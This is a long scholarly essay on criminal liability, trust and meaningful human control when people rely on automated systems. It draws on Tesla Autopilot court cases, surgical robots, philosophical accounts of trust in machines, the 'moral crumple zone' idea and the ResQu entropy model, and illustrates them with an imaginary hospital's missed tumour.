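A Swiss court was similarly strict about a crash in 2016. The driver of a Tesla was busy with his phone while the car's semi-autonomous Autopilot was on. The lanes shifted at a construction site, but the car kept to its path and hit a signal trailer and the vehicle towing it, causing considerable property damage. The driver blamed a malfunction and tried to shift responsibility to Tesla. The court held that he had to stay attentive and in control throughout. It found him grossly negligent because the construction site was clearly visible and he had paid no attention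 for at least 20 seconds.

In both cases, the machine was helping with a task that was still the driver's responsibility. The principle of reliance lets a person count on others to do their jobs, but not hand over a job that the law has left with that person. The same applies in a puzzle discussed by the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden, in which a navigation device tells a driver to turn right in fog and the car ends up in a river. The driver would have had to check the directions just as carefully if they had come from a passenger or a misprinted map. The judgments are therefore weak evidence that people may never rely on machines.

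Legislators can change whose task it is to watch the road. Since 2017, German road traffic law has let drivers of highly automated cars turn their attention away from the road, provided they stay ready to take over. Switzerland had no such provision at the time of the Tesla case, though one might not have helped the driver, since his car needed constant supervision and the construction site was in plain view. The Swiss judgment illustrates what German lawyers call the control dilemma, in which people who have handed over the driving still have to watch as closely as if they had not.

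Fateh-Moghadam (2019) makes a deeper objection in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (*Responsibility for Innovation in Criminal Law*), arguing that a learning AI system is a source of danger rather than a responsible person on whom one may rely. He draws on a 1987 decision of the Bavarian Supreme Court about animals, which are not governed by reason and are generally unpredictable. Whoever has an animal in their sphere of control must keep it from hurting people. Likewise, whoever runs a self-learning care robot must first ask whether they may leave the work to an unsupervised machine at all, and must then keep checking that the robot does it properly.

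Fateh-Moghadam supports this with Luhmann's distinction between two kinds of expectation. People revise a *cognitive* expectation when events prove it wrong, as they do with a weather forecast. They keep a *normative* expectation even when someone violates it, and blame the violator. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, people learn that the technology is worse than they thought. They may still insist that such cars should brake for pedestrians, but that is a demand on the people who designed, programmed and approved the car.

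The objection combines two claims, that machines are unpredictable and that they do not act for reasons. The first is true only of some machines. A barrier that opens when someone scans a card is predictable, and a diagnostic system that stopped learning before delivery may have a steadier error rate than a tired doctor. The second is true of all current machines, but it doesn't rule out relying on them, as drivers rely on their brakes. It does affect what justifies the reliance. The anaesthetist may presume that the surgeon is competent without having seen her results, because the law treats her as someone who can understand and follow her duties. A machine can't be treated this way, so people need evidence that it works.

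### Certified robots in surgery

The legal scholar Janneke de Snaijer suggests that an official certificate could provide this evidence. Her proposal concerns surgical robots under Swiss law and appears in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024), the first part of the collection *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives*.

The law is fairly clear for some robots. A surgeon steers the DaVinci robot entirely with joysticks and pedals, so it is legally an extension of her hands. One doctor cited by de Snaijer thinks a surgeon needs about 15 operations at the console to become familiar with it and another 50 to operate it correctly. If she uses the robot without the necessary skill and injures the patient, she is negligent for having taken on the task.

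Other robots do part of the work by themselves. STAR stitches soft tissue, and did so without human help in 60% of cases. CARLO cuts bone with a laser and uses sensors to monitor the cut. Surgeons have to watch these robots and be able to finish the operation without them. De Snaijer thinks Swiss law expects too much supervision, because a surgeon who checked every tiny movement would lose the benefits of the robot. A surgeon can be liable if the robot injures the patient, but once robots are the medical standard, she can also be liable for operating without one.

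De Snaijer would apply a principle of mistrust until the responsible authority has certified the robot as safe, and the principle of reliance afterwards. The surgeon would still have to check the operating plan, inform the patient and step in if she noticed a defect. Eventually it would become risky to ignore the robot. If CARLO warned that a bone could not be cut in a certain way, a surgeon who went ahead would need to document a good reason.

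Swiss law does not currently treat the European CE mark, which shows that a product meets safety requirements, as enough reason for a surgeon to trust a robot. This caution is reasonable, partly because a certificate describes the device as it was when assessed and is weak evidence of the condition of one hospital's equipment two years later. De Snaijer also limits her argument to robots that are not fully self-learning, and a surgeon can at least see where the robot is cutting. In the same collection, Tatjana Hörnle asks what supervisors can realistically do when they no longer understand how a learning robot makes its decisions.

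### May machines rely on people?

Software cannot be negligent, so the question is what its maker may assume about the people the machine will encounter. A human driver approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at a red light could normally assume that the pedestrian will stay put. May the maker of a self-driving car rely on the same assumption and program the car to drive on at full speed?

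Makers can rely on people to some extent. If they explain the risks clearly, they may assume that customers will use the product correctly. They also don't usually have to plan for people who deliberately hurt themselves or others, just as a shop can sell axes without suspecting every customer of planning murder. Makers can rely on others less when a product is dangerous or easy to misuse. For example, German law requires motorists to secure parked cars against unauthorised use, and a motorist who doesn't may share the blame for what a thief does with the car.

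Hilgendorf argues, however, that makers must program their systems to cope with errors that occur with some statistical frequency, such as reacting slowly or jerking the steering wheel in shock. A maker who ignores these errors is negligent. Makers therefore need research on how people actually behave, and cannot simply write a manual for ideal users.

Machines should, for now, rely on people less than people rely on each other, for two reasons. First, self-driving cars are still unfamiliar, and a pedestrian who notices an empty driver's seat may get confused and do something unusual. Second, the principle of reliance exists partly because human attention is limited. A driver who watched one pedestrian closely enough to rule out any surprise would miss the rest of the road. A car with several sensors can track the pedestrian and everything else at once, so its maker has less need of the principle.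 The car should therefore slow down near the crossing even though it has right of way. If it does all it can and still hits the pedestrian, courts would have to ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The first reason will weaken as people get used to these cars, but the second will get stronger as sensors improve. If the rule is permanent, though, people who know that machines will make up for their carelessness may become more careless. For example, some drivers of semi-autonomous cars will foreseeably ignore a request to take over, so the maker should design the car to switch on its hazard lights and come to a safe stop. Courts could still find such a driver negligent, because the maker's duty to plan for a mistake does not excuse the driver who makes it.

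### May machines rely on each other?

When two machines interact, the question is whether the maker of one may assume that the other works properly. Self-driving cars that exchange data might have their own version of the principle. If one car signals that it is braking, the car behind could act on the signal without confirming it. This version would not cover cars outside the network, whose makers would have to plan for other road users' foreseeable mistakes, but not for completely unusual events.

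The rule is difficult to apply to self-driving cars partly because a car often cannot detect whether a person or a computer is driving the vehicle next to it, or what information that driver is using. The number of information sources the car itself has also matters. If a self-driving car follows another company's navigation system into a river, its maker can hardly claim it was entitled to trust the directions, because the car had sensors that should have detected the water. It is easier to give machines such backup sources than to give them to people, which again weakens the case for letting machines rely on others.

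Reliance also works best when there is a clear division of labour. A manufacturer that buys chips from a supplier may assume they are free of defects after reasonable testing, because the supplier has agreed to do that part of the job. Strangers contribute code to open-source projects without any such agreement. A developer who builds a medical system from that code therefore has a stronger duty to review it, and so does a company that connects its system to one that nobody has promised to maintain.

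### Punishment and general trust

The principle of reliance concerns trust between people who deal with each other in a particular situation. Criminal law may also protect a more general trust that others will respect one's life, health and property. Preetz (2025), in *Rechtsgutsverletzungen durch KI-Systeme im Spiegel der Funktion des Strafrechts*, builds on a theory of this general trust (*Generalvertrauen*) and asks whether that trust can survive when AI systems cause harm. He considers maintaining it by holding people criminally responsible or by holding the AI systems themselves responsible.

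Fateh-Moghadam gives strong reasons against punishing machines. Punishment confirms a rule after someone has broken it, but a machine that never understood the rule cannot break it in the relevant sense. Treating a machine as a responsible participant could also let the people behind it escape responsibility, because the principle of reliance would presumably apply and they could say that they had trusted the machine to do its part. He concedes that a future AI system that developed its own values and acted on them could violate a normative expectation, but he doubts that it would have any reason to submit to human criminal law.

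Holding people responsible seems more promising, but it will not cover every case. If someone dies because of a system that everyone built, tested and used with proper care, there is no negligent person to punish. General trust would then have to depend on something else, such as compensation or a public investigation that leads to changes.

### The missed tumour under the rule

Suppose a German prosecutor investigates possible negligent bodily harm at the imaginary hospital whose radiologist agreed with the label "clear" and sent home a patient with a tumour. Everyone involved relied on someone or something else, and the principle of reliance protects some of them better than others.

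| Who relied | On what | Does the rule protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | The hospital retesting the system after he installed the new scanners | Yes, unless he knew that nobody would |
| Radiologist | The maker's accuracy figures | Yes, until something suggests that they no longer apply |
| Radiologist | The label "clear" | Probably not, because reading the scan is still her task |
| Hospital | The system working as the maker described | Only after reasonable tests, and new scanners are a reason to repeat them |
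| Hospital | The radiologist reading carefully | Only if it gave her enough time |
| Maker | The hospital using suitable scanners | Yes, if it gave clear warnings, but less so if it knew hospitals often ignored them |

The radiologist is in much the same position as the Munich driver. She signed a report stating that she had looked at the scan, and the software was there to help her. If she looked properly and a careful colleague would have missed the tumour too, she was not negligent. If she only glanced at the scan because it was labelled "clear", the label is no defence. She may even be negligent for accepting more scans than she could read properly. That seems harsh if her manager set the pace, though it would help her if she had reported the problem to him.

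The case against the hospital's managers seems stronger, because they knew about the scanners and the shorter reading times, and they had to organise the work so that others could do it safely. A prosecutor would still need to identify which manager was responsible for the retest.

The prosecutor also has to prove that proper care would have spared the patient the harm, for example because the tumour was treatable eight months earlier. According to Fateh-Moghadam, this is especially difficult with machine learning, because it is hard to establish what a properly developed system would have done. He adds that such proof is often difficult in ordinary medical cases too, and that people do not regard this as leaving intolerable gaps in the criminal law.

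### What would let the radiologist rely on the system as on a colleague

If a second radiologist had read half of the scans, the first would not have had to read them again. At least four things would have to change for the software to take the second radiologist's place.

First, the system would need a task of its own, because its label is only advice as long as the radiologist has to sign for every scan. The hospital could decide that no human reads scans that the system rates as very clearly normal. The law and medical standards would have to permit this, as German traffic law now permits some drivers to look away from the road.

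Second, someone would have to test the system on this hospital's scanners and patients, and again after every relevant change. The radiologist would not have to run the tests herself, but she would need to know that they had been done. She may presume that a colleague is competent because of the colleague's qualifications, but the maker's certificate does not cover the new scanners.

Third, and this may be the hardest condition to meet, the system's failures would have to become noticeable. The right to rely on someone ends when there are concrete signs of error. Colleagues often give such signs by looking exhausted, hesitating or asking for a second opinion. But a system that reads scans can start missing tumours while its labels look the same as before. If the law let a doctor rely on the system until she noticed something wrong, she would be safe from prosecution when the patient was in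 most danger. The system could flag scans that differ from those it was trained on, and the hospital could have people reread a random sample of the scans rated normal. Neither measure would catch every error, but both would produce signs that somebody could act on.

Fourth, someone else would have to take over the responsibility she gives up. When she relies on a colleague, the colleague answers for any careless reading. A machine cannot be held responsible, so named people at the hospital and the manufacturer would have to answer for the testing, the sampling and the decision to let scans go unread.

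## The view that only people can be trusted

Nobody can hold a scan-reading system responsible for a missed tumour, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust it either. They think people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a shelf, but that it is a category mistake to speak of trusting it. Many of them also have a political worry, that calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for the people who built and sold it to avoid blame. One way to compare this view with its rivals is to ask who let the patient down when the imaginary hospital's system labelled her scan "clear".

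### Goodwill, commitment and blame

In Hawley's example, someone trusts a friend to look after a precious glass vase. If the friend carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be upset, but it would make no sense to demand an apology from the shelf. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes this passage and explains the difference by saying that people, unlike shelves, can make moral commitments.

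Distrust seems to need a commitment too. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, recounts Hawley's observation that people either rely on something or don't, whereas they can trust a person, distrust them, or do neither. Distrusting a colleague comes close to accusing her of something, but a radiologist who ignores a system's labels because they are often wrong isn't accusing the system of anything.

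Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives a more systematic version of the argument. He finds three conditions that all the main accounts of trust share: the person who trusts is confident in the other party, believes it is competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. AI systems can meet all three. The accounts then differ over why the other party will do as hoped:

- On the rational account, the motive doesn't matter. Trusting is predicting that someone will do something.
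- On the affective account, the other party acts from goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on it.
- On the normative account, the other party ought to do it, and deserves blame for failing without a good reason.

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective test because nothing matters to it, even if a programmer makes it imitate emotion, and that it fails the normative test because blaming it makes no sense. That leaves the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which sounds wrong. Ryan also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who pointed out that people sometimes trust those with a poor record, for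 example when they sign a peace treaty.

These examples show that trust between people often involves more than prediction, but they don't quite show that prediction is never a kind of trust. Ryan rejects the rational account largely because it leaves out the possibility of betrayal, but its defenders never agreed that trust requires that possibility. A better reason for excluding machines from trust is that they cannot commit themselves to anything or answer for what they do.

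Even this reason may exclude only the machines that exist so far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, a leading defender of the affective account, as writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Ryan limited his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. His argument depends on whether anything matters to a system, and the fluent apologies that general-purpose systems can now produce on request are weak evidence that anything does.

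Animals are a harder case. Ryan says that someone whose dog tears up the couch can be disappointed in the dog but not betrayed by it. The computer scientists Lewis, Marsh and Pitt point out that a person with a service dog trusts it not to lead them in front of a car, although the dog is not their equal and has promised nothing. They use this example against Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises. The example is also a problem for Hawley's account, but less of one for an account that requires only goodwill.

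Ryan writes that when an AI system's decision harms someone, the developers or users have breached that person's trust by not taking adequate precautions, while the system itself can only disappoint. He discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but Johnny will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, yet admits it would be unfair to say that Johnny betrayed him, because its software did not allow it to do anything else. If the hospital's system could not have labelled the scan differently either, the patient's complaint has to be against the people who built it, bought it or used it.

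### Does the word "trustworthy" help people avoid blame?

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that called for trustworthiness in the technology as well as in the people and organisations around it. Ryan accepts trust in people and organisations, but thinks that extending it to the technology diverts responsibility from them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, also objected. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues quote his remark that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)".

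Ryan imagines a self-driving car that crashes because of a fault in its decision-making system. He says it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by pointing out that the car was acting autonomously. He also rejects Matthias's conclusion that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. He thinks companies that release such machines should answer for the harm, and he would welcome it if this made them more cautious. This is a good reason to give companies a duty of care and to make them pay for harm, but it doesn't really answer Matthias's argument about blame and control.

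Lewis and colleagues are more concerned with marketing, and separate AI as a technology from "AI" as a word that sellers use to make a product sound impressive. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a large call-centre company proposed to watch employees at home through their webcams, with an "artificial intelligence system" looking for broken rules. The system would classify images and check them against a list. Lewis and colleagues remark that if a person did this work, people might call it mindless. Calling the system intelligent makes it seem like a separate party with its own judgement, which distances the managers who chose it from the consequences.

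They also accuse some sellers of calling a system "trustworthy" while selling it, then saying after an accident that it learned things and is no longer under their control. Something similar happened in 2020, when an algorithm helped set British A-level grades. The public complained that the algorithm had got the grades wrong, but according to Lewis and colleagues it almost certainly did what people had designed it to do.

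Others fear that the damage will spread beyond particular companies. Freiman reviews criticisms of "trustworthy AI" and warns that people may give responsibilities to agents that cannot bear them, which would weaken accountability and liability. Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, expects that people will start treating a system's mistakes as malfunctions for which nobody is responsible. Her example is a bank that turns down a loan because its model did, leaving the applicant with nobody to blame.

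This worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of these writers tests whether people blame a company less when it has described its system as trustworthy. The public could blame the A-level algorithm without anyone having called it trustworthy. Ryan himself quotes a passage in the European guidelines that calls for ways to ensure responsibility and accountability before and after a system goes into use. The objection therefore seems stronger against advertising than against the guidelines.

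Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". The new term is more accurate, but a company that wants to avoid blame can just as easily say its reliable system malfunctioned. Lewis and colleagues don't expect much from correcting people's language. They cite experiments from the 1990s by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, in which people behaved politely towards computers despite knowing they were machines. They would prefer creators and sellers to explain what a system does, how and why, in terms the people affected can understand.

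### Trusting a rope

Nguyen thinks philosophers have overlooked a kind of trust that people have in objects. Trusting something to do a job in this sense means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A person with this attitude tends both to accept immediately that the thing will work and to dismiss doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can still make them question it.

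A nervous beginner halfway up a cliff relies completely on the climbing rope but does not trust it, because she keeps wondering whether it will hold. An experienced climber trusts the rope and thinks about the climb instead. Nguyen noticed the same difference between reliance and trust after another driver swerved across the road and hit his car head-on. He still thought most drivers were well-meaning and relied on them as much as before, but he no longer trusted them, because he could not stop worrying about them.

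Nguyen also explains why objects can seem to betray people. People feel betrayed when their own memory fails, although it never promised them anything, because it had been working as a part of them. Cars and phones can become almost as closely involved in what a person does. A driver whose steering fails feels something sharper than the annoyance of someone whose shelf collapses. Nguyen calls this sharper feeling alienation, and considers it either a type of betrayal or something very close to it.

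The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds, roughly, that such feelings are really about the manufacturer. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, not about the maker's good intentions. The same point applies to the hospital, where an honest maker's system may still fail on new scanners.

Nguyen's account fits the radiologist well. If she has accepted thousands of labels without questioning them, the missed tumour may shock her as a failure of her own eyesight would. It applies less to the patient, who had no such relationship with the system and may never have heard of it. Nguyen doesn't claim that anyone can morally criticise an object, and he means his account to add to theories of trust between people, not replace them. The patient can therefore still say that people let her down. One of them may be the radiologist, whose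 unquestioning trust would be part of the complaint because her job was to question the label.

Someone else could have done some of the questioning for her. Nguyen accepts that a memory researcher can study how fallible memory is and still trust her own memory of breakfast. Similarly, a hospital could audit the system every month while its radiologists accepted individual labels. Their trust would be less dangerous if the audits were good and somebody told them when the results got worse.

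### Delegating without supervising

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo describes trust in technology more simply. In a 2017 passage that Donati quotes, she writes that as digital technologies improve, people increasingly expect to trust them with important tasks "by delegating and refraining from supervision". This description can apply to a machine whether or not it has motives, and Ryan cites Taddeo's earlier work to support the point that artificial agents act without emotions or attitudes.

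On this description, the radiologist officially has little trust in the system, because she has to look at every scan herself. But the hospital reduced her supervision of the system when it shortened her reading time. If she only glanced at the scans and copied the system's labels, the hospital had in practice delegated the reading to the system without announcing it.

The description doesn't identify who should answer for this, and it doesn't clearly separate trust from neglect. A manager might leave a system unsupervised because they have good evidence that it works or because they have forgotten that it exists. But the description does draw attention to the decision to reduce supervision. The patient can ask who made that decision and what evidence they had that it was safe. Those questions lead to the hospital's managers more directly than a debate about whether software has goodwill.

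### The people behind the system

Another reply is that trust in a machine is mostly trust in people. Philip Nickel, a philosopher of technology, distinguishes two kinds of account of trust. One treats trust as a rational choice, which brings it close to reliability, and the other attributes motives to whoever is trusted. Caltagirone and colleagues, who report this distinction, agree that it is unclear how the second kind could apply to a device. They propose extending trust to devices by analogy, so that someone who trusts a device is trusting the process that produced its results and the people who designed it, who belong to a network that also includes producers and regulators.

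Ryan says something similar about the auction site eBay. Users rely on the website to work, but they trust the company to protect them from swindlers. He disagrees with Tavani and the philosopher Jeff Buechner, who think people can trust a mixed group of humans and artificial agents as a whole. Ryan thinks adding a machine to a group of trustworthy people doesn't make the machine something one can trust.

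A network gives the patient several people to complain to, which brings back the problem of many hands. Caltagirone and colleagues concede that their view doesn't settle who is legally responsible for a system's outputs. The example of the old rope suggests that the network also has to include whoever looks after the particular system, so the person who should have ordered a retest on the new scanners matters at least as much as the designers.

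Most of the parties behind the system are organisations, which poses a difficulty for the view that only people can be trusted. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) explains that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. Bennett responds by extending to groups an account of trust as commitment, which would cover hospitals and manufacturers.

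Even if Hawley was right and the patient could only rely on the hospital, the hospital would still have had a duty to test what it bought, and she could still sue it. So an organisation can be answerable even if nobody can, strictly speaking, trust it. This weakens the link between the two halves of the view, because showing that machines are not fit objects of trust does not by itself show who must answer for them.

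### Between a person and a shelf

Donati thinks that people who say we can only rely on technology, not trust it, treat a self-driving car like a bookshelf. She also thinks that some of their opponents, the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, define trust so broadly that it loses its moral side. Simion and Kelp call an AI system trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. On their account, we can call a scan reader that keeps missing tumours untrustworthy without assuming anything about its motives.

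Donati prefers the approach in *Keep Trusting* (Zanotti, Petrolo and Chiffi, 2023). As she describes it, trust in AI and trust in people are different notions with a common core. Both start from reliability but also have an ethical side, which for AI includes fairness and transparency. Donati goes a little further and suggests that trust comes in degrees, with sophisticated AI systems somewhere between people and inanimate objects. A driverless car may have to "choose" which pedestrian to hit, and she thinks such a choice has a moral significance that a shelf's collapse lacks.

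High stakes alone cannot explain this difference, because a collapsing bridge may kill more people than a car. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines, which are simple devices with terrible effects. She answers that an autonomous weapon assesses the situation and decides whether to attack, and that people cannot be sure what it will do. This distinction is real, but it may only mean that the designers have more to answer for, since they decided in advance how the weapon would assess situations they could not foresee. Donati herself says that developers have to build ethical principles into such systems.

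Donati's position implies that the missed tumour was more than an equipment failure. It may feel that way to the patient, who lost eight months because of what looked like a judgement about her. But Donati doesn't think AI systems are moral agents, and she leaves her proposal open for further work, so it is hard to say what more the patient could demand on the basis of it.

### When the choice of words changes who must answer

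Much of this dispute makes no difference to the patient. Ryan, Nguyen, and Lewis and colleagues disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine, but none of them thinks that current scan-reading software should be held responsible for a missed tumour. The same person at the hospital failed to order the retest, whether the radiologist "trusted" the software's label or merely "relied on" it.

The choice of words matters more when a hospital gives instructions. Suppose its managers told the radiologists to trust the system. If they meant trust in Nguyen's sense, they were asking the radiologists to stop questioning individual labels, and blaming a radiologist for obeying would be unfair. If they only meant that the system usually works, the radiologists still had to look carefully at each scan. A hospital that never says which it means can choose the more convenient meaning after something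 has gone wrong.

The choice of words can also affect what a hospital asks for when it buys a system. A scan reader might be reliable on average but miss more tumours in women than in men. A hospital that asked only for reliability might never check this, whereas trustworthiness, as Zanotti and his co-authors define it, includes fairness. Ryan could reply that the hospital should just ask for equal accuracy. That seems better than asking for reliability or trustworthiness, because the maker can test for it and the hospital can check the result.

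Ryan's political objection applies most strongly to sales material, but even there the word "trustworthy" could work against the seller. A maker that tells hospitals they can trust its system to find tumours has arguably made a commitment of the kind Hawley described, and the hospitals can hold the maker to it. But if the hospitals take "trustworthy" as a description of the machine, the maker can later say that the machine behaved unexpectedly. A hospital can prevent this by having the contract state how many tumours the system may miss, on which scanners, and what the maker owes if it misses more.

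## The view that responsibility should follow control

On one view, how much blame a radiologist deserves for agreeing with a system's wrong label depends on what she could influence and understand. A contract can set what the system's maker owes the hospital, but it does not determine how much blame she deserves. Even if the patient trusted her completely and she trusted the system completely, that trust does not make her answerable for something she could not have changed.

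Matthias used the same principle to argue that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. But many who hold the view today think engineers and managers can arrange the work so that somebody has enough control to be responsible for the result. They disagree about how much control is enough and how to tell whether anyone has it.

### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Governments promised to keep a person involved in decisions to use force, and critics replied that this person might only press a button by reflex when a light came on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that real control must meet.

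Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their conditions from the philosophers of free will John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they accept. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply both conditions to people and machine together.

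The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system that reads medical scans could fail in the same way. If most of the training scans with tumours came from one cancer clinic, the system might learn to recognise that clinic's scanner, and its results would look excellent until a hospital used it with other scanners.

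The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be at the controls when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Without this condition, a hospital could escape responsibility by buying a system that nobody there could control.

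The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. The same could easily happen in a hospital. The maker's engineers know that the system handles some scanners badly but think checking is the hospital's job, while the radiologist knows she is responsible for the reports she signs but has never heard about the problem with the scanners.

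Tracking is harder to apply because somebody has to decide whose reasons count. A fast system that catches most tumours may respond better to a manager's wish to shorten the queue than to a radiologist's wish to miss nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this choice to moral argument and don't specify how reliably a system must respond. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the whole concept as still fairly vague and contested in law. But tracing at least gives a hospital something definite to do before it switches a system on, which is to record the name of the person who understands the system's limits and knows that they will have to answer for it.

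### The operator as a crumple zone

If no one had enough control to be held responsible, people may blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Porter and colleagues apply much the same idea to legal liability with the term "liability sink".

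*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* provides some experimental evidence that people blame drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid. Participants read about an accident involving a driver and an automated car. They rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated whether the driver could have taken control successfully.

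People do take some account of control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, ratings of a human's responsibility for a legal decision fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7 as the AI's part in it grew. Perhaps people reduce an operator's share of responsibility when the operator has less control, but not by enough.

### Matching accountability to control

In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) want organisations to prevent mismatches between control and accountability in advance, so that nobody has one without the other. They define control as understanding what a system is doing and being able to predict and influence it. They define accountability as having to justify one's conduct to someone who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to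 do it. Sometimes a person who has control without accountability leaves someone else accountable without control, as when a manager cuts a radiologist's reading time but the radiologist still has to sign the reports.

In their theory, who should answer depends on how far the system acts and adapts by itself.

| The system | Who can still control it | Who should answer for results |
|---|---|---|
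| Simple enough for users to follow and correct | Users, if developers give them the means | Users, with developers answering for the means |
| Too complex for users, but not for developers | Developers, for example by stopping it from learning further | Developers |
| Opaque even to developers | Developers in part, by restricting where people can use it | Developers |
| Pushed by management beyond what developers can handle | Mainly senior management | Senior management |

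The restriction in the third row is called an operating envelope. Developers who trained a face recognition system only on well-lit photographs might block it from processing any others. An envelope would have helped the patient with the missed tumour. If the scan reader had rejected images from scanners it had not been tested on, the radiologist would have read the scan without a misleading label, and the hospital would have noticed the problem on the first day.

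The third row departs from the principle that people should answer only for what they control. Grote and colleagues would hold developers accountable even when they have lost much of their control, because this gives them a reason to regain some of it. They mention teams that built chatbots for Amazon's Alexa and had to keep the conversations engaging. Most of these teams used scripted rules instead of large language models, which kept the conversations within socially acceptable limits. Like Ryan's demand that companies answer for the machines they release, this argument supports duties and liability better than it supports blame.

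Grote and colleagues suggest that developers, users and managers should negotiate who controls what, and renegotiate as the system changes. They cite researchers who worked with a public health agency on a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, the group chose a model that everyone could understand over far more complex ones that were slightly more accurate. Such negotiations will be harder when one side is much stronger. Grote and colleagues themselves complain that Uber refuses to disclose the algorithms it uses to match and rate drivers. They hope that a shared norm of accountability will persuade powerful companies to give way, but they leave it to later research to test whether it does. They consider patients only indirectly, by assuming that patients will benefit from good alignment.

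### Putting a number on the human share

These accounts don't show how to tell whether a particular operator has much influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure it. They use entropy, which in information theory is a measure of uncertainty. If Z is a result that can take several values, each with a probability p(z), its entropy is

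H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess how it will land. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Let Y be the machine's output and Z the final result. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the result that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the machine's output. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the human, and define the human share as

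H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 if the output always determines the result, and 1 (100%) if the result doesn't depend on the output.

Suppose the hospital's system labels half of the scans "suspicious" and half "clear", and the radiologist follows either label 90% of the time. Her verdicts also divide evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the label, her verdict is as uncertain as the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so H(Z|Y) is 0.47 bits and her share is about 47%. If she follows the label 99% of the time, her share falls to about 8%.

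Real hospitals see fewer suspicious scans than that, which makes the radiologist's share much larger. If the system labels only 5% of scans "suspicious" and she still follows 99% of its labels, her share is about 25%. She disagrees as often as before, but there is less uncertainty overall, so her disagreements account for more of it. A hospital that compared two departments by this measure would therefore have to check that they saw similar patients.

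The formula assumes that the people and the machine behave consistently over time, and that someone can observe them for long enough to estimate the probabilities. A radiologist who tires in the afternoon, or who gets used to the system, violates the first assumption. The model also ignores how long decisions take and assumes that there is no random noise inside the combined system. This last assumption matters because a radiologist who ignored both the label and the scan and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. One who always wrote the opposite of the label would have a share of zero. The measure captures how far a radiologist's verdicts vary independently of the machine, which is useful only if she is exercising judgement.

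Douer and Meyer apply the formula to an imaginary weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. They also assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, has the same priorities as its designers and sees different evidence from the machine. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share drops below 20%, even though the operator has the final word. The share is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since an organisation can meet the requirement without giving that human any real influence.

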